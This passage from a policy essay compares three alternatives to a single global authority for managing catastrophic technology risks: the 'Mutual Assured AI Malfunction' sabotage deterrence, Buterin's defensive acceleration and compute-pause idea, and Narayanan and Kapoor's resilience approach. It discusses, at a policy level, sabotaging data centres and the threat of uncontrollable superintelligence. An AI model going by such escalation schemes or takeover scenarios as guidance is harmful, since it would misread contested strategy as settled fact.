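First Things makes a different objection, that the effort after the Cold War to build a "rules-based international order" failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine or to restrain Iran's allied militias. That is true, but the order had no authority above the states. Hamilton would have predicted this failure, and a federalist could cite it as an argument for a stronger institution.

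### Three ways to do without a single authority

Opponents of global control still need some answer to the dangers Bostrom described. Three proposals would each deal with part of them.

| Vulnerability | Deterrence by sabotage | Defensive technology | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1:** a few people can cause mass destruction | No, because they have no large project to sabotage | Yes, if a defence exists and reaches people in time | Partly, if the first attack leaves time to recover |
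| **Type 2a:** powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | Partly, while rivals can see and reach the project | Partly, though a strong defence can alarm rivals | Little, though it helps survivors |
| **Type 2b:** many people each do slight damage | No | Only if it makes the harmless choice cheaper | Partly, if the damage is moderate |
| **Type 0:** nobody knows of the danger | No | Only by luck | Partly, if enough people survive |

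### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers can hold each other back without a common authority, through an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because every government knows this, none expects a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper contends that this already describes the world fairly well, and recommends that governments make it more stable by stating in advance how they would escalate and by building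 large data centres away from cities.

This moves nuclear deterrence to an earlier stage. Governments would no longer wait for a weapon that allowed a safe first strike, but would stop a rival from acquiring it. Whether that works depends on how often sabotage succeeds. In the earlier example of a weapon that would let its owner dictate to everyone else, cheating stopped paying only when the chance of failure was above 80 percent. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of noticing the project and a 70 percent chance of then stopping it, the overall chance is only 56 percent. With three independent opportunities it rises to

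1 − 0.44³ ≈ 91 percent

Deterrence therefore looks much more promising if AI advances over years than if a project can go from ordinary ability to superintelligence in weeks. Spreading the project's work over many sites would make deterrence harder still.

Governments also disagree on what would count as a bid for dominance. Such a bid would be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also run hospital software, and ordinary AI research may turn into a bid without anyone announcing it. Scher and colleagues' draft would also permit sabotage, but only after the members had agreed on limits and ways to check them. Without such rules, each government would have to decide for itself when to attack, and the attack might start the kind of war that a Type 2a vulnerability threatens.

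To stop terrorists, the strategy proposes tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models, rather than relying on sabotage. These measures help most before a dangerous model is public.

### Buterin's defensive technology

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration, as an alternative to global control. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include air filters and better vaccines against pandemics, software with a mathematical proof of its security, and online tools that help people judge which claims to trust. He argues that freedom does better where defence is easier than attack, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent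 and govern itself locally.

Air filters show how this differs from the High-tech Panopticon. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. The outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than two thirds of those infections. If filters stop 80 percent of transmission wherever people install them, and cover the places where 80 percent of transmission happens, they prevent 64 percent of it. Each case then leads to

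3 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.08

new ones, so the disease still spreads, but very slowly. A second measure that cut the remainder by a fifth would bring the figure down to about 0.86 and end the outbreak. Nobody would have to identify the attacker or watch anyone's hands. But a disease that infects ten people per case requires a 90 percent reduction, and filters in shops and offices do little for people who share a home.

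Buterin's approach also requires that a defence exist. Nothing comparable to an air filter would protect people from the bomb Bostrom imagines, which is made of glass, metal and a battery. The approach would be much stronger if every danger had an antidote, as Tabarrok hopes, but nobody has shown that this is true. Missile defences could make a first strike less attractive, or they could encourage a government to strike first and rely on them to stop the weakened retaliation.

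In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if legal liability for AI harms was not enough. Large AI chips would keep working only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all these chips at once, so no government could exempt its own or switch off only those of its enemies.

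This last resort is a form of international control, proposed by a writer whose main aim is to avoid concentrating power. The three bodies would have much less power than a world government, since they could stop the chips but not tell anyone how to use them. Any one of them could still threaten to shut down much of the world's AI unless it got its way.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the premise of most plans for global control. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, much like electricity or the internet, and consider "superintelligence", as usually described, an incoherent idea. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because businesses and public bodies change slowly. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI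 turns out to be an ordinary technology, with familiar harms such as inequality. They prefer resilience, preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when anyone can obtain one. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI and say it must become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the present order becomes a goal in itself.

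Under Bostrom's own definition, an economic collapse counts as devastation only if world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. If a disaster cut GDP by 60 percent, the economy would take about 11 years to return to half its former size at 2 percent annual growth, but about four and a half years at 5 percent. Resilience measures such as spare parts for power grids, food stocks and working local governments could therefore determine whether the same event counts as devastation. They would also help after an accident that nobody foresaw, where police and inspectors would not have known what to look for. But no emergency plan would help if an experiment destroyed the Earth, and recovery would come too late for the billions of people a pathogen could kill before a vaccine arrived.

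Much depends on whether institutions can adapt as fast as AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. This is useful evidence against an imminent takeoff, but it applies only to the models tested, and AI already does a growing share of the leading developers' research. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which would give some warning if the gap began to close.

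Better hospitals and sturdier power grids would be worth having even if that warning never came, and they give a would-be dictator little new power. But they do nothing to stop two governments from racing to build a system neither can control. Kapoor and colleagues accept that gap mainly because they forecast that human institutions will set the pace of change.
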